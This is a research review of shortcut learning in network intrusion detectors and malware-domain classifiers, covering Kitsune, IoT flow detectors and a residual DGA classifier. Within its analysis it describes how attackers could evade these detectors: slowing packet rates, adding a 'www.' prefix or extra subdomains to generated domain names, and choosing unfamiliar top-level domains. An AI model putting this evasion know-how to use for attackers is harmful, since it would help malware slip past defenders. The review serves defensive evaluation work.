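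*Taking the Red Pill* (2023) reports a similar result for software that looks for vulnerable source code. At a false-positive rate of 2.9%, a neural network with 1.2 million parameters found 81.8% of the vulnerable snippets. A linear classifier with 66,000 parameters, which looked only at short runs of code symbols, found 96.3%. The paper warns that such results stay hidden when researchers compare a new model only with other complex ones.

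A baseline can show that a test is easy before anyone tries to explain the model, but it can't reveal how the model works. The boxplot rule's success shows that packet volume is enough to separate the two parts of the capture. Kitsune received 115 statistics as input, however, and might have relied on others.

### What happened when the attack slowed down

Jacobs and colleagues studied this question with Trustee. They reproduced Kitsune's results and drew a sample of 300,000 packets, half of them benign. Kitsune outputs a score, not a class, so they measured fidelity by R². The full tree had a fidelity of 0.99 and still had 0.94 when pruned to three branches.

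The pruned tree uses only two statistics, both fading packet counts for a single sender. One has a λ of 0.01 and a threshold of about 2,700, which a sender would reach by sending roughly 19 packets per second continuously. The other has a λ of 1 and a threshold of 139, which would take roughly 96 packets per second. The three branches predict anomaly scores of 0.018, 5.338 and 12.49.

A tree could reach high fidelity, measured by R², just by telling benign packets from malicious ones, because most benign packets scored far below most malicious ones. The counts also correlate with many of Kitsune's other statistics, so the tree might have used one statistic in place of another, as the VPN detector's tree did.

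In the capture, Jacobs and colleagues found a flood of ARP requests, which a machine broadcasts to find the device with a given address on the local network. They reported that the packet rate during the attack was about six times the benign rate. Their rounded totals imply a larger increase, from about 29 packets per second in the first 70 minutes to 213 in the last 50.

For their intervention test, Jacobs and colleagues spread out the ARP requests from the infected devices to keep the packet rate below a limit. They drew the limits at random from 10 to 50 packets per second in one version of the capture, 30 to 70 in another and 50 to 90 in a third. They kept the packets in their original order and the ARP replies at their original times. They then trained Kitsune on the same benign traffic as before and compared its scores on the first 200,000 packets after training.

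The anomaly scores fell with the attack's packet rate until they were within the range of the benign traffic, so no alarm threshold could cleanly separate the two. This confirms that Kitsune depended on the speed of the attack. However, the test can't isolate the effect of packet counts, because spacing out packets also lengthens the gaps that Kitsune measures. Jacobs and colleagues give no detection rates for the slower attacks, so it's unclear how many packets would have gone undetected at a particular threshold.

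Some benign packets in the altered captures also received very high scores, which Jacobs and colleagues couldn't fully explain. They believe that moving the attack packets changed the statistics for nearby benign packets, since everything Kitsune calculates depends on the fading counts. An operator who wanted to avoid false alarms would have to set the threshold above these scores and would miss more attacks.

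### Is volume a shortcut?

Mirai floods its targets with more traffic than they can handle, so high volume is a legitimate sign of a flood. It is a much less reliable sign of the earlier stages, when Mirai infects a device, contacts its operator's server and scans for new victims. A detector that responds only to volume might miss the infection and raise the alarm only once the device is attacking someone.

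According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Mirai capture mixes scanning with a DDoS attack on a server, and real traffic is unlikely to show such a strong contrast. Mirsky and colleagues describe only infection and scanning.

Real scanning can also be fast. A presenter at NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group, had deliberately infected a camera with Mirai, and it scanned at 147 packets per second. That rate would have stood out in the Mirai capture, where the whole network averaged about 29 packets per second before the attack. But on Mirsky and colleagues' surveillance network, each camera normally sent 195 to 350 packets per second, depending on the model. The packet rate alone wouldn't have revealed the infected camera there, though Kitsune might have detected it from something else, such as the size of its packets.

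Attackers can also slow down, but a bot that scans at a quarter of the speed needs four times as long to find the same number of victims. Changing a packet's time-to-live value has no such drawback. Some attackers would accept the delay to stay hidden, so volume is a shortcut for a detector meant to recognise Mirai infections, but not for one meant to recognise floods.

### Kitsune on other data

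Jacobs and colleagues stress that their findings concern the Mirai attack and don't imply that Kitsune is unfit to detect other attacks, provided it trains on representative data. Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, later ran it on five datasets with its default settings:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere IoT | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.948 |
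| Mirai capture | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.935 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.838 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.022 | 0.214 | 0.040 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.011 | 0.975 | 0.022 |

Kitsune did well on the three datasets of attacks on internet-connected devices and badly on the two more general ones. The rarity of attacks explains part of the gap, since even a moderate false-positive rate sharply lowers precision when nearly all traffic is benign. But the false-positive rates were also high. Judging from these figures and the published accuracies, Kitsune flagged about 45% of the benign traffic in CIC-IDS-2017. In UNSW-NB15, it flagged about 29% of the benign traffic and only 21% of the attacks, which is worse than guessing.

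The test may have put Kitsune at a disadvantage. Some datasets lacked a clean benign period for training, so Hesford and colleagues used the first benign traffic available. They also took random samples from the largest files. Sampling removes packets and so distorts the packet rates, which Kitsune relies on heavily.

Researchers have continued to use the Mirai capture as a benchmark. *Decentralized Online Federated G-Network Learning for Lightweight Intrusion Detection* (2023), for example, combines it with two HTTP floods from BoT-IoT, so all three of its test attacks involve heavy traffic.

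Hesford and colleagues' results show again why a simple baseline is useful. They judged a three-layer neural network the most versatile of the four detectors they tested, with an average F1 of 0.854 against Kitsune's 0.557. On every dataset, the network had 100% recall, and its accuracy equaled its precision. A detector that raises any false alarms can get those scores only if it labels nothing benign, so the network must have flagged essentially everything. On the Mirai capture, where about 91% of the test samples were malicious, this was enough for an F1 of 0.951, higher than Kitsune's.

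## IoT intrusion detectors that used recording times and ports

Jacobs and colleagues extracted surrogate trees from trained detectors. In their September 2026 study, Roy and Minu instead looked for shortcuts by removing whole groups of features, training new detectors on the rest and comparing the scores. This method does not involve explaining any model. Their data came from CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices (the Internet of Things, or IoT).

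### The laboratory and its labels

*Labelled IoT flow-based network traffic dataset for cyberattack detection* (Martínez, Cambra and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built at the University of Burgos in Spain. Raspberry Pi computers acted as IoT devices on a wired network with a data hub, a web server and one dedicated attacker. Every machine kept the same role and address throughout. The dataset has 3,617,388 flows, about a fifth of them attacks. A separate recording of benign traffic supplied 849,395 of the flows, and the rest came from 126 captures made for the attack sessions.

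Martínez and colleagues labelled a flow as an attack if it overlapped with the attack's recorded time window and involved the attacker's address. In ARP spoofing, the attacker tricks other devices into sending their traffic through the attacker's machine. The relayed flows may not contain the attacker's address, so for ARP spoofing the team labelled every flow in the time window as an attack.

A model could copy this rule because one machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows outside the spoofing category and each type of attack had its own recording period.

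### Scores with and without each group

Roy and Minu compared four kinds of model: LightGBM, which builds gradient-boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network and a linear classifier. They assigned 80% of the captures for each attack to training and 20% to testing, and repeated this with three random seeds. The scores are macro-F1, here the plain average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign traffic, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

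| Features | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps (75) | 88.36% ± 6.42 | 89.11% ± 6.49 | 88.66% ± 6.42 | 89.86% ± 6.42 |
| Without host identifiers (69) | 88.07% ± 6.50 | 89.09% ± 6.48 | 88.65% ± 6.43 | 89.33% ± 6.45 |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.58% ± 8.18 | 92.59% ± 8.18 | 92.55% ± 8.18 | 90.62% ± 7.00 |
| Behaviour and timestamps (61) | 99.28% ± 0.42 | 97.37% ± 1.17 | 84.07% ± 13.03 | 90.62% ± 7.00 |

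When Roy and Minu removed the host identifiers (the machines' addresses and hardware makers), scores barely changed. Scores rose only when they also removed the two port numbers and 12 fields about the application and protocol. They conclude that these fields had made the models rely on details specific to the laboratory.

That gain is uncertain because LightGBM improved by only about four points, while the standard deviation between runs was six to eight points. Since no score can exceed 100%, its mean and standard deviation on behaviour alone imply that one of the three runs scored only about 83% or 84%, less than the average with all 75 features. The other models improved too, but they were presumably tested on the same three splits, so their gains aren't independent confirmation. A gain on every split would be more convincing, but Roy and Minu don't report the scores for each split. *Cross-Layer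 Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) also holds out whole recording sessions, but uses ten seeds.

The three nonlinear models scored within 0.04 points of each other on behaviour alone, which Roy and Minu take to mean that the features limited performance more than the choice of model did. The identical standard deviations suggest that the choice of test captures also mattered a great deal.

The experiment removed the ports and the application fields together, so it can't show which of them was responsible. Older datasets provide better evidence about ports. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) trained random forests on the destination port alone and tested them on equal numbers of benign and attack flows. Across ten datasets, most of these forests were 70% to 100% accurate. One reason is that port scans touch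 many ports, while simulated users visit only a few services. The port was much less useful when attacks and benign browsing both went to web servers.

### What removal can show

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains that retraining provides information about the learning algorithm, not about one trained model. The original LightGBM model may therefore still have relied on the attacker's address, while the retrained one switched to ports or application fields. Roy and Minu could have checked this by changing the addresses in the test flows and running the original model again. SHAP could also have suggested whether the original model used the address, but not how well a retrained model would do without it.

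Removing features has an advantage over attribution when a feature is harmful. If a detector does better on new captures without a group of features, that is direct evidence against using the group. An attribution method can give a feature a high score whether or not the feature helps on new data.

Kostas, Just and Lones (2024), in *IoTGeM*, combined the two approaches for ten attacks on IoT devices. They tested each feature alone under cross-validation, on another recording session and on another dataset. They kept a feature only if it did better than chance on the other dataset and in at least one other test. After a further search for good combinations, they used SHAP to see which of the remaining features their detectors relied on.

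### Why trees could use the recording times

Suppose the attacks in a dataset took place between hours 10 and 12 and between hours 20 and 22. A decision tree can isolate the first period with two splits on flow start time, one at hour 10 and one at hour 12, and the second period with two more. Within each period, the tree can use packet sizes or durations to separate the attack from benign traffic.

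A linear classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

score = w · x + wₜ × t + b

Here x is the behaviour, t the time and b a constant. As t increases, its effect on the score can only rise steadily or fall steadily. If it makes hour 21 more suspicious than hour 15, it also makes hour 11 less suspicious than hour 15, so the classifier can't single out both attack periods. In Roy and Minu's experiment, adding timestamps left the linear classifier's score at 90.62%. Its timestamp weights averaged about 0.26 in absolute value, while the largest weight on a behavioural feature was about 5.92.

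A neural network can represent time windows, but this one's average recall for DoS attacks fell from 99.89% to 72.52%, with a standard deviation of 47.57 points across three runs. Those figures are only possible if two runs caught nearly every DoS flow and the third caught about 18%. Roy and Minu don't explain the failed run. The network may have learned a pattern in the training data's recording times that didn't hold for the test captures.

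Splitting the data by capture didn't prevent the trees from using time, because all the captures of a given attack were made in the same period. A tree that has learned when some of the DoS captures were made can identify the others by their dates. With timestamps, LightGBM's macro-F1 was 99.28% when the data were split by capture and 99.57% when split at random.

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, found a similar problem in encrypted-traffic classification. In one dataset, where each capture contained a single app, holding out whole captures lowered their model's macro-F1 from 0.992 to 0.567. Part of that drop occurred because some apps had so few captures that all of them ended up in the test set. In a second dataset, recorded on a national research network, holding out whole days didn't change macro-F1, but holding out servers lowered it by 0.192.

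To check for this, Sharma and colleagues recommend training a small decision tree on each identifier separately before training the main model, then choosing a data split under which none of these trees can predict the label. A tree trained only on timestamps would probably have exposed the problem in CyberFlowIoT-GICAP. In most of the older datasets that D’hooge and colleagues examined, time alone gave an accuracy of 85% or more.

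Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic works poorly when each attack was recorded on its own day. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) tried this split on the 2018 successor to CIC-IDS-2017, and macro-F1 fell from about 0.8 to 0.02, mainly because seven kinds of attack occurred only in the later part. When the study instead divided each class into earlier and later flows, the score stayed at about 0.8. Neither split can show whether a detector would recognise a known attack on a new date. To test that, researchers would have to repeat each attack in several separate periods and record benign traffic in all of them.

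### Which attacks the behaviour reveals

The average scores hide large differences between attacks. This is the average recall with behavioural features alone:

| Attack | Attack flows in dataset | LightGBM | Neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS floods | 593,576 | 99.94% | 99.89% | 94.01% |
| Network and port scans | 51,155 | 99.92% | 99.83% | 91.91% |
| SQL injection | 33,814 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.77% |
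| Password guessing | 223 | 92.75% | 66.03% | 28.82% |
| False messages to devices | 486 | 88.56% | 86.47% | 45.90% |
| ARP spoofing | 61,042 | 35.66% | 35.52% | 35.48% |
| DNS beaconing | 1,611 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Floods and scans change the volume and timing of traffic, which flow statistics record well. Roy and Minu call these signs of an attack "genuine" and "invariant", but they tested them only on captures from the same laboratory, made with the same tools. Kostas and colleagues trained boosted trees on ordinary flow features and detected UDP floods with an F1 of 1.000 in a separate session from the same dataset, but the F1 fell to 0.001 on a dataset from another network. Features calculated over short runs of packets transferred much better for some models, with a best F1 of 0.941 for the same attack.

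Roy and Minu attribute the low recall for ARP spoofing to the similarity between relayed traffic and normal local traffic. Some of the missed flows may also be ordinary traffic that never passed through the attacker's machine, because Martínez and colleagues labelled every flow in the time window as an attack. Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's recall to 99.50%. Because 86% of all flows in the spoofing captures have the attack label, a model could reach that recall by flagging nearly everything recorded in that period.

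In DNS beaconing, an infected machine contacts its operator at regular intervals through domain-name queries. Each query looks normal. Only the repetition is suspicious, and a row describing one flow doesn't show it. The beacons were also rare, at 0.15% of the flows in the captures.

With all 75 features, the three nonlinear models caught 27.78% of the beacons. Roy and Minu say the models had memorised the attacker's address, but their published results don't establish this. The models that caught no beacons lacked the ports and application fields, including the requested server's name, as well as the addresses. Every beacon flow involves the attacker's address, so memorising it doesn't readily explain why the models with all the features missed 72% of the beacons.

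Roy and Minu suggest combining many flows to detect beaconing, for example by measuring how a machine's queries vary over a session. This could bring back a shortcut, because D'hooge and colleagues warn that statistics grouped by IP address can reveal which machine is the attacker when machines never change roles, as in Burgos.

### Flows from one capture on both sides

A random split lets near-copies of training flows leak into the test set, which *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), another study of IoT detectors, tries to avoid by training on the earlier part of each capture. To measure this leakage, Roy and Minu also trained LightGBM on randomly split flows:

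| Features | Recall, split by capture | Recall, random split | Macro-F1, split by capture | Macro-F1, random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps | 80.60% | 93.49% | 88.36% | 87.99% |
| Without host identifiers | 79.65% | 93.65% | 88.07% | 88.00% |
| Behaviour only | 89.25% | 94.45% | 92.58% | 88.65% |
| Behaviour and timestamps | 99.86% | 99.42% | 99.28% | 99.57% |

The random split raised recall by up to 14.00 points, which Roy and Minu attribute to leakage. But macro-F1 stayed about the same or fell, unlike in Campos's experiments on CIC-IDS-2017. With behavioural features, the random split produced more false alarms, and precision dropped from 86.78% to 73.44%.

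Some of the rise in recall may not be due to leakage. The two kinds of split can put different proportions of each attack in the test set, and LightGBM detects floods far better than spoofing. The earlier table gives its recall for each attack with the split by capture. Weighting those figures by each attack's share of the whole dataset gives an overall recall of 94.4%, almost exactly what LightGBM scored with the random split. A different mix of attacks could therefore account for the entire five-point rise on behavioural features. It may also account for part of the 14-point rise, but Roy and Minu don't report the recall for each attack needed to check this.

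### The checklist

Roy and Minu end with four recommendations for testing IoT intrusion detectors:

1. Keep all the flows from one capture or device on the same side of the split.
2. Remove host identifiers and absolute timestamps before training.
3. Use several random seeds and both tree models and neural networks, and report the mean and standard deviation.
4. Report recall for each attack as well as the overall score.

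The second recommendation matters most for this dataset because splitting by capture didn't remove the time shortcut. The checklist doesn't cover ports, although Roy and Minu blame them for some of the overfitting and D'hooge and colleagues advise researchers to remove them. It also doesn't require a test on another network, so a detector could meet all four recommendations and still fail there, as Kostas and colleagues' flood detectors did.

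## A neural detector of malware domains and its five shortcuts

Context-less domain classifiers receive much less information than intrusion detectors, only a single domain name without addresses, ports or recording times. Even so, Drichel and Meyer found five shortcuts in a neural network that was then the most accurate classifier of this kind. Malware authors could exploit four of them by slightly changing the domain names their malware generates.

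### From characters to a score

*Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers* (Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the network in two versions. The binary version labels a domain name benign or malicious, and the multiclass version also predicts which malware family generated a malicious name. Both classify non-existent domains (NXDs).

Suppose the input is mwkwhvkdpp.info, a name that the Conficker malware generated. The binary version processes it in these steps:

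1. Convert the letters to lower case and replace each of the 15 characters with a number that stands for it.
2. Add 238 zeros on the left, so that the input has 253 numbers, the maximum length of a domain name.
3. Replace each number with a list of 128 values. The network learns these lists during training, and characters that play similar roles get similar lists.
4. Slide 128 filters along the sequence, each covering four neighbouring positions, and then apply a second layer of 128 filters to the results.
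5. Add the sequence from step 3 to the output of the filters. This "skip connection" is what makes the network a residual network, and it makes deep versions easier to train.
6. Keep only the largest value from every four neighbouring positions.
7. Combine the remaining values into a score between 0 and 1, where a high score means malicious.

The multiclass version repeats steps 4 and 5 in eleven blocks with 256 filters per layer.

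Two details of this design make shortcuts easy to learn. Each filter covers four characters, so a single filter can match "www." exactly. The zeros go on the left, which aligns all names on the right, so only long names have characters far to the left. This gives the network a simple way to detect length.

Some earlier classifiers removed the top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .com) and any subdomains. Drichel and colleagues kept both because a feature-based classifier they wanted to include in their comparison needed them, and because the neural networks were less accurate without them. Choosing inputs because they improve accuracy makes a classifier more likely to rely on shortcuts.

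### Tests the network had passed

Drichel and colleagues did more than report a held-out score. They had benign names from RWTH Aachen University and from the engineering company Siemens, so they could train the binary version on one network and test it on the other. They also tested it on names from 17 months later, and on malware families that they had left out of the training data:

| Test | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
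|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out names, same university | 99.92% | 99.98% | 0.15% |
| Trained at the university, tested at the company | 99.76% | 99.99% | 0.47% |
| Trained at the company, tested at the university | 99.87% | 99.98% | 0.24% |
| Tested 17 months later | 99.78% | 99.77% | 0.22% |
| Tested on unknown families | 98.52% | 97.17% | 0.13% |

These results are much better than the intrusion detectors' results on unfamiliar data. With the alarm threshold set to allow an FPR of 1%, the network also caught 98.8% of the names generated by CharBot, an algorithm that other researchers had designed to evade such classifiers. CharBot takes the name of a popular website, replaces two of its characters and adds one of 22 top-level domains.

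These tests did not rule out shortcuts. A test on another network exposes a shortcut only if the feature it relies on behaves differently there, and failed queries at a university and at a company come from similar sources, such as typing errors and outdated software. The malware families' behavior hadn't changed either. CharBot imitated an attacker but never added a subdomain.

### Reproducing the result

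Drichel and Meyer took up to 20,000 malicious names per DGA from DGArchive, which then contained about 123 million names from 106 DGAs. Their benign names came from about 35 million NXDs that RWTH Aachen University recorded over one month in late 2017, on a network that also serves student residences and a hospital. From these, they removed every name that DGArchive listed as malicious, then selected as many benign names as they had malicious ones.

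They then divided the names into two sets of about 1.2 million each. They trained four copies of each version of the network on the first set, each time holding out a different quarter of the names for testing. The binary version had an average accuracy of 99.86%, a TPR of 99.98% and an FPR of 0.26%, close to the original results. The multiclass version had an F1 of 78.7%, averaged equally over all the families and the benign class. Drichel and Meyer kept the second set so that they could explain predictions for names the networks had never seen.

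### Choosing among 20 attribution methods

An attribution for this network is a list of relevance scores, one for each character. Drichel and Meyer compared 20 methods on the multiclass version because it has many more classes than the binary one. They considered only methods that use the network's weights, since these had done better than black-box methods such as LIME in earlier comparisons. Nineteen came from an existing software library, including 12 variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The twentieth, B-cos, replaces parts of the network to make its calculations easier to interpret, so the network it explains is slightly different and slightly less accurate.

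Drichel and Meyer used the criteria that Warnecke and colleagues had proposed, with two adjustments. Measuring descriptive accuracy requires removing the most relevant features, which here are characters in a domain name. Deleting a character also shortens the name, which may itself affect the prediction. Replacing it with the padding symbol keeps the length but puts padding in the middle of the name, which never occurred in training. They used both methods, removing between one and ten characters.

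They also redefined stability. All 20 methods give the same answer every time for the same network, so Drichel and Meyer measured how much the explanations varied between the four trained copies. They argued that an analyst would be confused if the explanations changed after every routine retraining. These are the five methods they chose:

| Method | Descriptive accuracy, characters deleted | Descriptive accuracy, characters replaced | Sparsity | Variation between copies |
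|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | **0.128** | 0.259 | 0.751 | 0.182 |
| B-cos | 0.133 | **0.200** | 0.648 | 0.173 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.156 | 0.228 | 0.599 | 0.104 |
| LRP, α2β1 rule | 0.198 | 0.392 | **0.791** | 0.227 |
| Deep Taylor | 0.131 | 0.303 | 0.663 | **0.081** |

Lower scores are better except for sparsity, and bold marks the best score among all 20 methods. The z+ rule had the best score for replaced characters on the unmodified network. Speed didn't affect the choice, because every method took less than a hundredth of a second per name.

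A method could qualify by doing well on only one criterion. The α2β1 rule produced the sparsest explanations but was among the four worst methods on both measures of descriptive accuracy, and a sparse explanation is of little use if it highlights the wrong characters. Drichel and Meyer later noticed that the rule sometimes highlighted only characters that counted against the prediction, even when the network was very confident. They eventually preferred integrated gradients, deep Taylor and the z+ rule. B-cos explanations were too similar to the others to justify the loss of accuracy.

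### From relevance scores to a suspicion

A million explanations are too many to read one by one, so Drichel and Meyer grouped similar ones with DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. DBSCAN starts a cluster wherever enough points lie close together, extends it through neighbouring points and leaves out isolated ones. The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance. Here each point was the list of relevance scores for one domain name. Drichel and Meyer ran the algorithm separately for each attribution method and each class, then looked through the clusters by hand.

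They displayed every name as a heatmap, colouring characters green if they supported the predicted class and red if they counted against it. Suppose the network labelled www.mwkwhvkdpp.info benign, with these invented relevance scores:

| Part of the name | www | . | mwkwhvkdpp | . | info |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance for "benign" | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Colour | Green | Green | Red | Pale green | None |

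The random-looking letters count against the benign label, but the prefix outweighs them. If a cluster of names had the same pattern, an analyst would suspect that the network relies on "www." to recognise benign names. But the heatmap can't show why the prefix matters. The network might respond to the three letters, the extra dot or the greater length of the name.

When the heatmaps suggested a feature, Drichel and Meyer checked how often it occurred in the training data:

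| Names in the training data | Benign | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of dots | 7.12 | 1.08 |
| Median number of dots | 5 | 1 |
| Maximum number of dots | 35 | 2 |
| Names starting with "www." | 3,382 | 183 |
| Different top-level domains | 413 | 258 |
| Top-level domains found only in this class | 274 | 115 |
| Names that could never resolve | 7.64% | 0% |

A researcher could have calculated all of these figures without explaining any model, much as BiasSeeker ranks packet fields before training. But it is hard to know what to count, because a domain name has no ready-made fields such as "number of dots", and the heatmaps narrowed the search. Drichel and Meyer needed experiments to find out whether the network used these differences.

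### Length and dots

In many clusters, all five attribution methods assigned high relevance to the dots in a name. Drichel and Meyer suspected that the dots mattered because they indicate a name's length and number of subdomains, both of which differed between the classes. No malicious name in the training data was longer than 59 characters, so the network could learn that any longer name is benign.

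Drichel and Meyer tested this with Qadars, the malware family whose names have twelve characters before the top-level domain. The multiclass network normally recognised Qadars with an F1 of 99.4%. They modified the family's algorithm to generate names of every possible length, with up to 100 names per length for each of six known seeds, and ran the resulting 147,000 or so names through the trained network.

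The share of names that the network attributed to Qadars peaked at the original length of twelve and then fell abruptly. The network assigned most of the longer names to other malware families, so a defender would still have received an alarm. But the share labelled benign jumped at total lengths of 69, 133 and 197 characters and exceeded half at some lengths.

The rules for domain names explain these numbers. Each part of a name between dots can have at most 63 characters, and Drichel and Meyer filled one part before starting another. With .com at the end, the longest name with a single dot has 63 + 4 = 67 characters. The next possible length is 69, because a new part needs a dot and at least one character. The third dot becomes necessary at 133 characters and the fourth at 197, so every jump coincides with an extra dot.

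The experiment is therefore better evidence that dots drove the benign predictions than that length did, although Drichel and Meyer present it as a test of length. They report no jump in the benign share for names of 60 to 67 characters, even though these were already longer than any malicious name in the training data. After each jump, the share fell as the names grew longer, whereas it should have kept rising if length alone were responsible. Drichel and Meyer suggest that longer names contain more random characters, which help the network recognise them as malicious. Length clearly affected which family the network chose, but its separate effect on the benign label remains uncertain.

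An attacker can easily change the number of dots by adding subdomains. Only 19 of the 106 DGAs generated names with more than one dot, and most of those did so because their suffixes contain a dot. Just two, Beebone and Madmax, put anything in front of the e2LD (the registered part). Benign failed queries often have many more parts because software generates them. Some antivirus programs, for example, check file signatures by looking up specially constructed names.

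### The "www." prefix

With every attribution method, some benign clusters highlighted "www." at the start of the name. Only about 0.6% of benign names in the training data had this prefix, but it was a strong signal because about 95% of the names that started with it in the balanced training data were benign.

Drichel and Meyer tested this shortcut directly on the binary network. They put "www." in front of every malicious name the network had detected and ran it again without retraining. Averaged over the four copies, the network missed 434,916 of the 585,907 names it had previously detected and still caught the other 150,991, or 26%.

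Because the padding is on the left, adding the "www." prefix replaces only the last four zeros and leaves every character of the original name in its old position. The resulting names are realistic, since an operator who has registered mwkwhvkdpp.info can add a "www." subdomain without registering anything else, and the malware's author only has to add four characters to each name the algorithm produces. CharBot's imitation of popular websites had been far less effective against the same kind of network.

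It's unclear how much of the effect came from the letters "www", because the prefix also adds a dot and makes the name longer. Drichel and Meyer could have tested this with a meaningless prefix of the same length, such as "qzx.", but they don't report doing so. If that prefix caused as many misses, "www." would be another case of the dots shortcut. Either way, a malware author can use the prefix to evade the detector.

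### Top-level domains

In other clusters, the top-level domain had high relevance in combination with other parts of the name. To test this, Drichel and Meyer removed one malware family at a time from the training data, trained four new networks and tested them on the missing family. Their main example is Mirai, the malware in the Kitsune capture. Its domain-generation algorithm always produces the same kind of random string and adds .online, .support or .tech.

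All four networks labelled every .online name malicious, every .tech name malicious and every .support name benign. Since the strings in front were all of the same kind, the top-level domain must have made the difference. Removing Mirai had removed every .support name from the training data, and Drichel and Meyer concluded that the networks tend to treat unfamiliar top-level domains as benign. The training data encouraged this, because 274 top-level domains occurred only in benign names and 115 only in malicious ones. (The counts don't quite agree, since they imply 139 shared top-level domains by one calculation and 143 by the other.)

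The .tech names don't fit this explanation, because that top-level domain had also disappeared from the training data. The heatmaps gave high relevance to the last two letters, "ch", which are also Switzerland's top-level domain. The training data contained 2,063 malicious names ending in .ch and only 51 benign ones. The network processes a name character by character, and it apparently caught the .tech names only because it treated .tech as if it were .ch.

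The role of "ch" is less certain than the rest of the explanation because it is inferred from the heatmaps and the counts. Only the difference between .support and .tech is an experimental result. Changing .tech to another unfamiliar ending without "ch" would have tested the role of "ch" directly.

Drichel and Meyer saw similar patterns for several other families. Their later claim that malware can bypass detection completely by using a top-level domain absent from the training data is too strong, because .tech was such a domain and the network detected every name that used it. An attacker would need to find one that works, which may mean testing candidates against a similar classifier. The Mirai family was also absent from the training data, so the test doesn't show how often the networks would miss a family they were trained on if its author changed only the top-level domain.

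### Names that could never resolve

Drichel and Meyer found the last shortcut by looking at which names were in the benign clusters. Several large clusters consisted of invalid names, such as those with a missing or nonexistent top-level domain. These made up 7.64% of the benign training names. All the malicious names were valid, because malware has no use for a name that nobody can register.

Attackers can't exploit this shortcut for the same reason. It mainly affects the reported FPR, since invalid names are probably easy to label correctly and make the classifier look better. The direct effect can't be large, because even if the network had made no mistakes on the invalid names, its FPR on the remaining names would have been 0.28%, compared with the reported 0.26%. Drichel and Meyer also raise a concern that is harder to measure: if a network can separate many benign names by their invalid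 form, training does less to develop features that distinguish valid benign names from malicious ones.

They found a related problem in clusters of names specific to the university, such as those containing its own registered domain. A classifier trained on a few of these names can label the rest benign without learning anything about malware. The 2020 tests give some idea of the effect. When Drichel and colleagues moved the university-trained classifier to the company, its FPR rose from 0.15% to 0.47%, while its TPR stayed almost the same. The increase may partly reflect other differences between the university's network and the company's.

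The evidence for the validity shortcut is the clusters and the counts. Drichel and Meyer write only that the network "most likely" learned it. They report no intervention test, such as replacing the top-level domains of malicious names with invalid ones and checking whether the network's predictions change.

### The same shortcuts in two other networks

Drichel and Meyer analysed only the residual network in detail, but they checked that the shortcuts were also exploitable in two older detectors. One is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a name one character at a time and keeps a running memory of earlier characters. The other is a convolutional neural network (CNN) without skip connections. Drichel and Meyer give no figures for either detector, so it isn't clear whether adding "www." was as damaging to them.

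If three different designs learned the same shortcuts, the training data are a more likely cause than any one network's design. That would also explain why years of work on better architectures hadn't removed the shortcuts. All three could achieve very high accuracy on the same kind of data, and researchers compared them by that accuracy.

### Why earlier explanations hadn't raised the alarm

Drichel and colleagues had already come across several of these features in a 2020 paper, when they examined the multiclass network's mistakes. The malware family Feodo generates names with 16 or 18 letters before .ru, and Blackhole generates names with 16. The network never confused the 18-letter Feodo names with Blackhole names, so it had probably learned to use length. It confused another pair of families only when their names shared a top-level domain.

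Drichel and colleagues treated these results as a description of what the network had learned. That is reasonable when the task is to identify the malware family, because Qadars does produce names of a fixed length with one of four endings. Relying on the same features is much riskier when the task is to decide whether a name is malicious, because the malware's author can change them.

Later in 2020, Becker, Drichel and colleagues did look for sources of bias, in *Interpretable Visualizations of Deep Neural Networks for Domain Generation Algorithm Detection*. Their tool grouped domain names by how strongly they activated each layer of a network, then trained a small decision tree to describe the groups. They applied it to multiclass versions of the LSTM and the CNN. The first layer of the CNN separated names mainly by length and top-level domain. Among names with at least two hyphens, length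 and the longest run of consonants were enough to separate most benign names from two malware families. Becker and colleagues noted that someone might use this to construct names that fool the model, but left that to later work.

Drichel, Faerber and Meyer (2021), in *First Step Towards EXPLAINable DGA Multiclass Classification*, took a different approach. They built a random forest called EXPLAIN from features that people had designed, on the reasoning that an analyst can trace its predictions back to those features. They tried 136 features and kept 76 in the best version, whose F1 was 78.6%, compared with 80.4% for the best residual network. These are some of the values for a mistyped benign name and for the Conficker name:

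| Feature | iee-security.org | mwkwhvkdpp.info |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vowels | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Longest run of consonants | 2 | 10 |
| Number of syllables | 4 | 2 |
| Length of the whole name | 16 | 15 |
| Length of the suffix | 3 | 4 |

EXPLAIN's feature list includes length and suffix, so a heatmap wasn't needed to find them. Its developers chose features by how well they separated the families and didn't consider which ones an attacker could change. Even when the inputs are known, the model's decisions are hard to follow. Drichel and Meyer later pointed out that EXPLAIN takes a vote among 360 decision trees up to 43 levels deep, using statistics that are themselves hard to interpret.

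In *Explaining Machine Learning DGA Detectors from DNS Traffic Data* (2022), Piras, Pintor and colleagues applied SHAP to a context-aware detector. They rebuilt EXPOSURE, an older system that calculates 24 features from a network's domain-name traffic. Nine of these features describe the time-to-live of DNS answers, which is how long a computer may store an answer before asking again. This is unrelated to the packet counter of the same name. SHAP ranked several of the nine features highly, and they also contributed to some of the misclassifications the researchers examined.

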